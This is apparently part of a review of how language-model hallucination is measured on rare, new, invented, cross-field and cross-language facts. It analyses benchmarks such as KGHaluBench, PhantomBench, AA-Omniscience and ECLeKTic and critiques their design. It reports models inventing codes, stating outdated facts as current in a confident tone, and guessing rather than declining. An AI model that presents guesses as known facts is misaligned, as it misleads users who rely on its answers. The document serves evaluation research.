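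Zhao and colleagues asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each entity. Software then split each paragraph into single claims and checked them against web pages found through Google. Under the strict score, a response earned 1 if the web pages supported every claim, and 0 if any claim failed or the model declined to answer. All eight models in the Wikipedia comparison scored lower on entities without a Wikipedia page. The researchers also ranked the names by their perplexity under Llama-3-8B, which is high when the model gives a name low probability. Models without search did much worse on the rarer names, while the drop was smaller for models with search.

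Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more on entities without Wikipedia pages. The strict score alone can't establish this, because making a false claim and declining to answer both score zero. However, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had the largest drops and declined fewer than 5% of prompts overall, so declining is probably not the main reason their scores fell.

Grader errors are harder to rule out. When Zhao and colleagues checked the claims the grader had marked as unsupported, 19% to 27% were not mistakes by the model. They report this rate for each model, but not separately for entities with and without Wikipedia pages. Fewer web pages can confirm a true claim about an obscure entity, so some of the gap may come from missing evidence. The test also leaves out the most obscure entities, because Zhao and colleagues dropped any for which no usable web pages remained.

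All these scores come from models released by mid-2024. Gemini 3 Pro's score on SimpleQA suggests that newer models recall many more obscure facts, but Smith and colleagues' 2026 results for scholarly references show that accuracy is still related to exposure. The older percentages therefore indicate the direction of the effect but are poor estimates of the size of the gap in current models.

### Not knowing the entity and not knowing its details

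A model can fail to say where an obscure painter was born because it can't identify her, or because it can identify her but not her birthplace. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures in *KGHaluBench*. Their program draws random entities from the roughly 118 million in Wikidata, considering less common types first so that people don't dominate the test. It then picks three random facts about each entity and prompts the model for a short overview that includes them. For Robin Williams, the model had to give his occupation, place of birth and children.

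The program first compares the response with the entity's Wikipedia description, using similarity of meaning for 70% of the score and shared words for 30%. If the result is too low, it counts the response as a hallucination about the entity. Otherwise it checks the three facts one by one. This gives two rates:

$$\text{breadth rate} = \frac{\text{responses that describe the wrong entity}}{\text{all responses} - \text{abstentions}}$$

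$$\text{depth rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect facts}}{\text{maximum attainable score}}$$

Among the 25 models, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, had a breadth rate of 60% and a depth rate of 52%. GPT-5's rates were 8% and 24%. Larger models nearly always describe the right thing but still get many of its details wrong. This fits the document counts, since many texts may mention a painter while only one gives her birthplace. Models may also fail to recall details they have encoded.

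The depth rate overstates hallucination, because Robertson and colleagues count an omitted fact as incorrect. A response that leaves out Williams's children is incomplete but not false. The first check agreed with human judges in only about 78% of cases, so the difference between breadth rates of 8% and 11% may not mean much.

KGHaluBench measures popularity with seven statistics, including page views, the length of the Wikipedia page and the number of facts in Wikidata. Robertson and colleagues weighted these statistics using the scores of 34 models on 51,000 questions, so the combined popularity score predicts how well models will do and is no longer an independent measure of exposure. They combine this score with an estimate of how hard each relation is to adjust accuracy when a random draw happens to be easy or hard. The adjustment reduces the average spread between repeated runs only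 slightly, from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points.

Random drawing doesn't reach the most obscure entities either. The program skips any entity that lacks one of the seven statistics, and two of those depend on a Wikipedia page. So it presumably excludes entities without a page, which made up half of Zhao and colleagues' sample. Robertson and colleagues also don't report results by popularity band, so their test can't show how steeply accuracy falls as facts become rarer.

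### Medical codes and frequency

Badhe and colleagues describe a strong inverse correlation between how often a fact appears in training data and how often models hallucinate about it. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no such correlation in a medical test, reported in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hospital discharge summaries with the relevant phrases already marked. For each phrase, the models had to supply the matching number from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts.

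Born and colleagues counted a code as hallucinated if it did not exist in the current US edition of the catalogue. They estimated how common each concept was by counting it in 100,000 discharge summaries. This frequency had a statistically significant correlation of −0.0386 with the share of hallucinated codes, but it accounts for only about 0.15% of the variation in that share. The frequency of the phrase itself had no significant correlation with hallucination.

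What the study counts may explain much of this. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45% of phrases and a non-existent code for 14%. For the other 41% or so, it gave a real code that belonged to the wrong concept. These answers are also false, and they outnumber the invented codes by about three to one. Born and colleagues don't report whether wrong-concept answers become more common for rare concepts.

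The task also depends on recalling every digit exactly. The last digit of each code is calculated from the others, and in nearly all of the malformed codes it didn't match. A model that recalls all but one digit of a common code can therefore still produce a code that doesn't exist. The prompt required a code for every phrase and offered no way to decline, so a model that followed it had to guess when it couldn't recall the code.

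The frequency measure is an even more likely cause. It counts how often a concept appears in discharge summaries, which are not the models' training text, and doctors don't normally write a SNOMED number beside each phrase. The phrases that most often led to invented codes included MCV, MCH and RDW, which are routine measurements of red blood cells. Training text could contain "MCV" thousands of times without ever including its code. Counting only the concept is like counting documents that mention Dante without checking whether they also mention Florence, and Kandpal and colleagues found that such counts stop predicting accuracy when few documents mention both.

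The calculation may have hidden part of the relation between frequency and errors. Born and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the data fit a straight line, and they don't mention taking the logarithm of frequency. If errors fall by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in frequency, a few extremely common concepts can weaken the correlation. Many concepts also occur only a few times in the test, which makes their error rates noisy. More specific concepts, which Born and colleagues think are rarer in training data, had more invented codes, and this correlation was slightly stronger, at 0.09.

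The slope that Smith and colleagues found in 2026 makes it less likely that these three models have stopped being affected by frequency, but nobody has shown that the same models are still affected on ordinary facts. The authors work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used its software to help label the test. They acknowledge that this favours their system in the accuracy comparison. It has little bearing on the count of invented codes, which anyone with the catalogue can check.

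A fairer test of frequency would be to count the documents in an open corpus that contain both a concept's name and its code, and compare that count with how often the models give any wrong code, real or invented. Running the same models on PopQA would show whether the weak correlation comes from the models or from the medical task.

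## Writing questions whose answers the model cannot have learned

A count of documents or page views can make it likely but not certain that a model never learned a fact. A wrong answer about an obscure painter may still be a failure to recall a stored fact. Refusals are just as hard to grade, since a model that declines may have had the answer. An evaluator can avoid both problems by asking about things that the training text cannot have covered. A wrong answer then can't be a recall failure, and the evaluator knows in advance that the truthful response is to decline or to say that the question assumes something false.

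Evaluators write such questions about either events after the training cut-off or things that don't exist. A model can answer them correctly only by luck. A model that gets 30 of 100 such questions wrong and declines the other 70 has an accuracy of 0, a hallucination rate of 30% and a net score of −30. A model that declined every question would get the best possible net score, so evaluators also have to include questions that the model can answer.

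### New facts and changed facts

For a model whose training text ends in June 2026, the winner of that summer's men's World Cup is a new fact, and the model has no stored answer. The name of the British prime minister is a changed fact. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July, so the model has a stored answer that used to be right.

The model should decline the first question. On the second, it would have to consider that its information may be old, though nothing in the question prompts it to. It could still answer truthfully by adding a date ("Keir Starmer, as of June 2026"), so the evaluator has to decide beforehand how to grade answers that include a date.

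Scores are hard to interpret if a question set mixes facts that changed with facts that stayed the same. Suppose an evaluator asks who holds each of 100 public offices, and 30 of them have changed hands since the cut-off. A model that always gives its stored answer can reach 70% accuracy while getting all 30 changed offices wrong. Without search, it cannot identify which 30 changed. If it declined every question, it would avoid 30 false answers but lose 70 true ones. Answers that state the date they apply to avoid this trade-off, which is a good reason to give them credit.

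### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually state one cut-off date for a model, but its knowledge doesn't all end on that date. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng and colleagues estimated the effective cut-off by measuring how well models predicted successive dated versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia pages. The version a model predicts best indicates when its knowledge of that source ends, and this was often well before the stated date.

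They traced the difference to two causes. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, and the software used to remove duplicates misses many near-identical copies, so older versions of a page can outnumber the latest one. The models in the study are old, but both causes could affect any model trained on web crawls. There is also less text about recent events, because people keep writing about an event for years.

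If the effective cut-off is earlier than the stated one, an evaluator who relies on the stated date will put unfamiliar events in the familiar split and understate the gap between the two. Treating facts the model has learned as unfamiliar does more damage to this kind of test. This can happen when later stages of training use newer text than pretraining did.

A practical way to check a model's training cutoff is to date every question and plot closed-book accuracy by month. If accuracy is 60% for events up to October, falls over the winter and stays at 10% from May, the set of unfamiliar questions should start in May, whatever cutoff date the developer gives.

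The remaining 10% would mostly be guesses. Some answers are public long before the event, such as the host city of the 2028 Olympics. Favourites often win, and a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer, as "How many seats did the government lose?" reveals that the government lost seats. To estimate how much guessing contributes, an evaluator can put the same questions to an older model whose training ended well before the events, although a more capable model may also be better at guessing. Questions with many possible answers, such as exact vote counts, are harder to guess correctly.

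A test set built from events after a model's training cut-off also goes out of date. A model trained on data up to January 2026 cannot have learned about events in March 2026, but one trained on data up to June could have, so a comparison of the two can use only events after June. By the time the next models come out, their training data may cover every event in the set.

The evaluator also has to know which model is answering, which consumer apps don't always show. In an earlier trial, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, couldn't tell which versions of the chatbots people were using in apps. It sampled three Gemini models through an API, the connection software developers use.

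One way to keep a test from expiring is to keep writing new questions from the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers 14 days and 2,100 questions about news events still unfolding within hours or days. The six chatbots had web search, and their accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o Mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. These scores mostly measure how well the chatbots search, because the events were too recent for the models to have learned about them in training.

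The same benchmark has variants with a false premise, which a truthful response would reject. GPT-5 got 85.0% of the ordinary questions right but only 19.0% of these. Grok 4 did best, with 70.0%. Access to current news evidently doesn't make a chatbot reject a false premise. With search switched off, the ordinary questions would test abstention, since any answer other than a refusal would be a guess.

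### Outdated answers from chatbots

Full Fact later tested how chatbots handle facts that change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the responses by hand. The Turkish news site TRT Haber, in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, lists the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support.

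The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Starmer as prime minister, about two months after Burnham had taken over. Some of Gemini's and Claude's answers gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. When asked for the year England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but an evaluator who asked only once could have recorded either year.

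Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether they were correct, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. The examples show that a reader can't tell an outdated answer from a current one by its tone, but they don't show how common outdated answers are.

It matters for the diagnosis whether the chatbots could search the web. The project description, Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, doesn't specify this, but at least one chatbot must have had access to live data. On 4 August, Gemini calculated the number of small-boat arrivals in the first half of 2026 from a total that ran to 1 August. No training text could have contained that total. (It subtracted July's arrivals but forgot to remove those of 1 August, so its answer of 12,210 was too high.)

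The Columbia Journalism Review explains that chatbots do not search on every query, so an outdated answer can come from the model's parameters even when search is available. Full Fact's test therefore illustrates outdated answers reaching users, but it is not a closed-book test of changed facts.

Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a much smaller and informal test from September 2026, had a similar result. With search enabled, Claude gave the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest phones after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Yet Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup. This may be because the World Cup question includes a recent year, while "the newest iPhone" gives no hint that a stored answer might be out of date. Evaluators could test this by asking each question with and without a date.

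### Invented names

Questions about invented entities don't depend on a model's training cut-off. A real but obscure item might be missing from one model's training data and present in another's, but an invented one should be missing from all of them. HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, includes a task of this kind called NonExistentRefusal.

Bang and colleagues write new questions for each evaluation, because a fixed list could end up in training data. They also require scores to vary little between versions, because the drawback of new questions is that no two evaluators use exactly the same test.

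Most earlier sets of invented concepts cover few fields or rely on language models to write the names, according to Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, who include HalluLens among the earlier work. They instead take real names apart and recombine the pieces:

1. For technical terms, their software joins parts of different words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words in a real term with new or borrowed ones, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".
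2. For events, works and places, it joins a phrase that is common in a category of names to a rarer phrase from the same category. This produces names such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human".
3. It searches for each result in Dolma, a public collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using four patterns of capital letters. It discards any name that occurs even once.

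This left 62,411 names, of which 36,901 are technical terms. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample and found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones. But they rated the invented events, works and places as less specific, which could make those names easier to recognise as fakes.

An exact search can't prove that no real thing has a given name. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that a real thing may be missing from the corpus, which ends in 2023. The search would also miss one that people write about in slightly different words.

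Technical terms have a further problem, because a new combination of words can still make sense. The invented term "levamisole dermatitis", for example, contains the name of a real drug, so a model's explanation that it means a skin inflammation caused by that drug is a reasonable inference from the words, even if no doctor uses the term.

### Rates on PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen asked whether each thing exists, what its name means, and when and where it originated or took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judged whether each response declined to answer, and any response that didn't decline counted as a hallucination. An explanation of "levamisole dermatitis" would therefore count as a hallucination unless the judge considered it an admitted guess. In a check on 120 responses, the judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other.

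On the full set, six small open models hallucinated an average of 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% when asked what the name means. The table gives rates for a wider range of models on a subset of invented events, works and places.

| | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
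| Qwen 3 (14B) | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS (20B), low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

The wording of the question can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, rarely claimed that an invented thing existed when asked directly whether it did. When asked where the thing had taken place or come from, it gave an answer four times out of five. An evaluator who asked only whether things existed would conclude that the model handles invented names well. But users are more likely to ask questions that presuppose the thing exists, because someone who has picked up a wrong name normally assumes it refers to something.

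Larger models did not reliably do better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates mostly fell as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Training on a specialised field had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, had an average rate of 47% on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. SaulLM, a legal model based on Mistral, had a rate of 90% on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral.

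More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS, whose rate on questions about place fell from 80.4% at the low setting to 67.5% at the medium one. But at the medium setting the model often ran out of space before giving a final answer, and Jung and Gonen excluded those runs. The runs that finished may have been on easier names, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The rates also miss some false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had declined to answer, and 11 contained false claims about related things. For example, a model can decline to describe a made-up festival and then describe a second festival that doesn't exist either. A grader that checks only whether the model declined will mark this response as truthful.

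### From invented names to rare real ones

Jung and Gonen argue that questions about invented names can stand in for questions about rare real ones, which are harder to grade because the evaluator has to find the right answer first. They compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented concepts, rare ones with no more than 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of eight models, two datasets and four question types, the rate of declining on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate on rare concepts and 0.322 with the rate on common ones.

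This is decent evidence that a model which often declines on invented names will also often decline on rare ones, but not that it declines on the rare names it doesn't know. A model that is generally reluctant to answer would decline often on both, and the models that did best on invented names (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3) also tended to decline more on common concepts. Most models seldom decline on common concepts, which leaves less variation to correlate, so general reluctance may not raise the correlation with those as much. The 64 points aren't independent, since every model contributes eight.

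Any substantive answer about an invented name is wrong, whereas an answer about a rare real name may be correct. Invented names can therefore help predict how often a model will decline to answer, but not how many of its answers about rare things will be false.

Another worry is that models may decline to answer because a name looks odd. Later training can teach a model to say "I'm not familiar with that" when it sees a strange name, and PhantomBench contains some very strange ones, such as "Convulorrhea" and "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". That habit would not help with a real village or a minor court case that has an ordinary name.

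A model may be more likely to invent details about a subject it has seen a few times than about one it has never seen. For example, it may treat a painter named in five training documents as known and invent her birthplace, but decline to answer about a painter it has never seen. The wrong details that Robertson and colleagues found in larger models' answers fit this pattern, and a test made up only of invented names would miss such errors.

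A model may decline questions about invented companies only because their names look odd. Evaluators could check for this by asking the same questions about invented companies, companies founded after the cut-off and obscure older companies. The new companies have ordinary names, but the model can't have learned anything about them. Evaluators would first need to check that no earlier business had the same name as one of the new companies. If the model declines on the invented companies but describes the new ones, it is probably reacting to odd names. If it declines on both, the obscure older companies show whether it can still answer when it does have the information.

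## Moving the test to another field or language

Evaluators change the field or language of the questions to test whether a model that is reliable on medicine is also reliable on tax law, or whether it can say in Portuguese what it learned from Korean text. Invented names can't test this, because they only show whether a model declines when it has nothing to recall. Changing the field or the language alters more than how familiar the facts are, so most of the work is ruling out the other differences.

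### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. They chose fields where people increasingly use language models and where work depends on precise facts. Together these fields account for 44% of US wages.

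A program built on GPT-5 wrote all the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is about the source, not programming. Jackson and colleagues also tested every question on models from several laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. Fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts first published in 2025, so the test measures specialised knowledge far more than recent knowledge.

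Models answer without looking anything up. The prompt names the topic, asks for only the answer, and tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and the grader marks 25 as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know but mentions two people who might be the answer, the grader marks the response as not attempted.

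In grading, an ordinary number only has to be right to the last significant figure, but a version or section number has to match exactly. In one example given to the grader, the right answer is version 1.5.0 of NumPy, a Python library, and "1.5" counts as incorrect, although it is incomplete rather than false. Software and law presumably have more answers that must match exactly than the humanities do, so part of any difference between fields may come from the grading.

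### From version 1 to version 1.1

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The table gives results for some of the leading models at launch and later. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the same row.

| | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
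| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 1 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 1 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 1 | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 1 | 57% | 86% | about 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), November 2026 | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), November 2026 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, knew less than half as much as GPT-5 but scored higher because it guessed much less often.

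Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that nearly all models answer correctly and the 600 questions it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The new version has 3,000 questions and a different grading model. The corrections show that the automatic filters had let some faulty questions through.

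On 1 November 2026, a different model led each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since Argon's net score was outside the top three, Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Despite having the best accuracy, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a false answer roughly two-thirds of the time when it didn't give the right one.

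These measures are easy to confuse. Argon was the model least likely to hallucinate and Carbon led on the combined score, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. The order may have changed since then, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first on Artificial Analysis' overall index of model capabilities, with a score of 65.

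The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year, but the models, questions and grader all changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) says that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and reports that models scored an average of 2 points lower on version 1.1, with a median difference of 0.6. The new questions are therefore unlikely to have caused the rise, and may have hidden some of it. The average drop is well above the median, which suggests that a few models lost much more than 2 points. These could be the strongest models, since they had the most to lose when saturated questions were removed. Grading changes, however, have raised scores at least once. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed a slight increase on several tests, including this one, to more robust grading.

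A comparison within version 1 is better evidence of progress. The best accuracy at launch was 39%, and bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives 57% for GPT-5.5 the following April. Even if GPT-5.5 had learned all 600 public questions, they could explain at most about six points of the increase. Recall of specialised facts therefore seems to have improved a good deal in five months. Caution did not improve similarly, since GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% was higher than GPT-5's.

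### What a change in ranking shows

At launch, the leading model varied by field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't address whether truthfulness in one field carries over to another. Suppose model A scores 10 in law and −8 in health, while model B scores 4 and −2. Both do worse in health, perhaps only because the health questions are harder. But harder questions can't explain why A falls by 18 points and B by 6, because both models answered the same questions. So the change in ranking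 is evidence of a real difference between the models.

The net score combines knowledge and caution, so it doesn't show why a model does better in one field than another. Model A may lead in law because it trained on more legal text, in which case its lead is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar facts. It may also be more willing to guess in health. To separate knowledge from caution, an evaluator would need the accuracy and hallucination rate for each field.

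Comparing one model's scores across fields is harder still, because the fields differ in several ways at once:

- **Difficulty.** The program aimed for questions that only an expert could answer, but nothing guarantees that an expert-level question in business is as hard as one in medicine.
- **Sources.** A statute has an official text, whereas published figures for a company or a mine may disagree or depend on assumptions. The program removed a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine for being ambiguous.
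- **Guessing.** A model has a better chance of guessing which of a few courts decided a case than of guessing a measurement to one decimal place.
- **Exposure.** Some fields have far more public text than others. This is the only one of the four that concerns the knowledge distribution, and AA-Omniscience doesn't measure it.

Smith and colleagues had a count of published works for each topic, so they could place topics from different fields on one curve. With a similar estimate for every AA-Omniscience question, an evaluator could compare law and health questions of equal exposure. If a model still did worse on the health questions, exposure would not explain the difference.

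Artificial Analysis's display of results by field also limits what outsiders can infer. It normalises scores within each field, showing the best model in green and the worst in red. This removes differences in difficulty between fields, which makes it easier to see which model leads. But it also removes any drop that all the models share, and a shared drop is what one would expect if training text covered a field poorly.

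Small differences between models may be due to chance. If the fields were equal in size, each had 1,000 questions at launch. For a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's results, the standard error of a net score on 1,000 questions is about 2.6 points, which is large compared with a winning score of 4.8. An average topic in version 1.1 has only 71 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon's net score on such a topic would have a standard error of about 7 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models answer the same questions, but a lead of two or three points in one field is still weak evidence that the leading model is better.

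### Common and obscure cases in US law

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by staying within one field and varying only which part of it they ask about. US case law suits this well. Every case has a name, court, date and outcome, so evaluators can ask the same question about a landmark Supreme Court decision and about a trial-court ruling that hardly anyone has cited.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on random cases from the three levels of the US federal courts: the district courts, which hold trials, the courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court. The simplest questions asked whether a case existed or who wrote the opinion. Harder ones asked about the legal issue or the holding, which is the rule the court applied to decide the case. Across these tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. These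 rates use the study's own measure, not the share of failures defined earlier.

The models hallucinated least about Supreme Court cases and most about district court cases. Among the courts of appeals, they tended to do better on the Second and Ninth Circuits, which include New York and California. Within the Supreme Court, errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. Lawyers have had decades to write about the Warren Court's decisions, while a recent decision may have little commentary yet. This is the pattern we would expect from document counts, and it appears within a single field.

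Comparing scores between courts is imperfect because some questions are easier to guess for one court than for another. Only nine justices sit on the Supreme Court at a time, so a model that can identify the year of a decision has perhaps a one-in-nine chance of guessing who wrote the opinion, while a district court opinion could be by any of hundreds of judges. An evaluator could offer the same number of names to choose from for every court, or subtract the score the model would get by always naming the most likely judge. Guessing affects comparisons between periods of the Supreme Court less, since the Court has had nine justices since 1869.

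The models in this study are from 2023, so its percentages are out of date. Its design is still useful, and later work has extended it to other places. *Place Matters* (2025) asked models to summarise the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney that applied to everyday legal problems people had described on Reddit, such as disputes over housing or employment. Human readers checked the summaries, and the hallucination rate differed significantly between the cities. Each comparison uses the same problem but different law, so the rates may differ simply because one city's rules are harder to summarise.

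More recent benchmarks usually treat law as a single category. HalluHard, for example, has legal cases as one of its four fields, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. AA-Omniscience could allow a finer comparison. One of its grading examples is a question about which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, which the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The right answer is Faulkner County, and the sample wrong answer is Polk County. If Artificial Analysis labelled its law questions by court and date, it could show whether current models still do worse on cases from lower courts.

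### The same fact in two languages

AA-Omniscience can't test transfer between languages, because all its questions are in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. Artificial Analysis measures multilingual ability separately with Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test with about 400 questions in each of 16 languages. A model that scores 90% in English and 70% in Yoruba may lack the facts, or it may know them but read Yoruba badly. Each question has four options, so the model also gets about a quarter of its random guesses right.

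A cleaner design is to take a fact documented in only one language and ask the model for it in that language and in another. For example, an evaluator might find a folk singer who has an article in the Korean Wikipedia but not in the Portuguese one, and ask in both languages where she was born. If the model answers correctly in Korean, it has encoded the fact, so a failure in Portuguese can't be due to missing knowledge.

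Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) at Google used this design for *ECLeKTic*. They looked for topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages and wrote 384 questions from those articles, then translated each question into the other 11 languages. This gives 4,224 pairs of a source-language question and a translation. Two scores summarise the results:

$$\text{overall success} = \frac{\text{pairs answered correctly in both languages}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

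$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{\text{pairs answered correctly in both languages}}{\text{pairs answered correctly in the source language}}$$

Overall success is therefore the accuracy in the source language multiplied by the transfer score. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of the eight models in the study, had an overall success of about 42% and a transfer score of about 65%, which implies an accuracy of about 64% in the source language. So out of every 100 pairs, it failed about 36 in the language where the fact was documented and another 22 only when the language changed.

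Overall success alone doesn't show whether a model has become better at transfer. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) gives an overall success of 27% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may carry more of its knowledge between languages, or it may just know more of the facts. If the transfer score had stayed at 65%, an accuracy of 72% in the source language would produce an overall success of 47%.

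The design also relies on Wikipedia as a guide to what the training text contains. A singer without a Portuguese article may still appear on Brazilian music sites, so a model could answer correctly in Portuguese without any transfer, and the test would make models look better at transfer than they are. Wikipedia is a more reliable guide for obscure subjects, because fewer other sites mention them, but models also know fewer of those subjects in any language.

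### Knowledge lost and meaning lost

A model may answer correctly in Korean and then wrongly in Portuguese for several reasons. The translation may have changed the question. The singer's name is a particular risk, because Korean names can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet, and the model may not connect the spelling in the question with the name it learned. The model may also read or write Portuguese poorly, or the grader may reject a correct place name because of its spelling. An evaluator needs to rule these out before concluding that the model understood the question but couldn't recall the fact.

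Two more tests help separate these cases. In the first, the evaluator puts the Korean article in the prompt and asks the question in Portuguese. If the model still fails, the problem is with the languages or the grading, since the model no longer needs to recall anything. In the second, the evaluator removes the article and adds the singer's name in Korean script to the Portuguese question. If the model now answers correctly, it had earlier failed to connect the two forms of the name.

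Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in Korean, and 36 of those 60 in Portuguese. Its transfer score is 60%. It misses 4 of the other 24 even with the article in the prompt, so those 4 can't be used to measure recall. Adding the Korean name fixes 8 of the remaining 20. So 12 of the 24 misses, half of the apparent loss of knowledge, had another cause. On the other 12, the model apparently understood the question and recognised the name but failed to recall the fact.

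Some of those 12 may have nothing to do with language. Models don't always give the same answer twice, and the questions a model got right once include some lucky guesses. An evaluator can measure this effect by asking a reworded version of each question in Korean. If the model gets only 54 of the original 60 right the second time, 90% is the best transfer score one could reasonably expect, and the evaluator should compare the 60% with that.

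ECLeKTic scores only whether answers are correct, so its scores don't distinguish a model that declines questions it can no longer answer in another language from one that answers them falsely. An evaluator can test whether a model stays cautious in languages where it can't recall a fact by allowing it to decline and counting false answers and abstentions separately in each language.

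## Scoring the gap and ruling out other causes

Suppose an evaluator runs a model on both splits, each with 1,000 questions. On the familiar split, the model answers 800 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and declines 100. On the shifted split, it answers 300 correctly and 280 incorrectly, and declines 420. The table shows five ways to score these invented results. The last column gives the change in points, with a 95% margin of error.

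| | Familiar | Shifted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 30% | −50 ± 3.8 |
| False answers, as a share of all questions | 10% | 28% | +18 ± 3.3 |
| Errors among attempted answers | 11% | 48% | +37 ± 4.6 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 40% | −10 ± 7.8 |
| Net score | 70 | 2 | −68 ± 6.2 |

### Why the measures disagree

Only the hallucination rate improves. It leaves out correct answers, so it describes 200 responses in the familiar split and 700 in the shifted one. It is tied to two of the other measures by a simple equation:

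$$\text{false answers as a share of all questions} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

The model answered 20% × 50% = 10% of questions falsely on the familiar split and 70% × 40% = 28% on the shifted split. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 50%, the shifted figure would have been 35%. The loss of correct answers therefore added 25 points to the share of false answers, and the lower hallucination rate removed 7.

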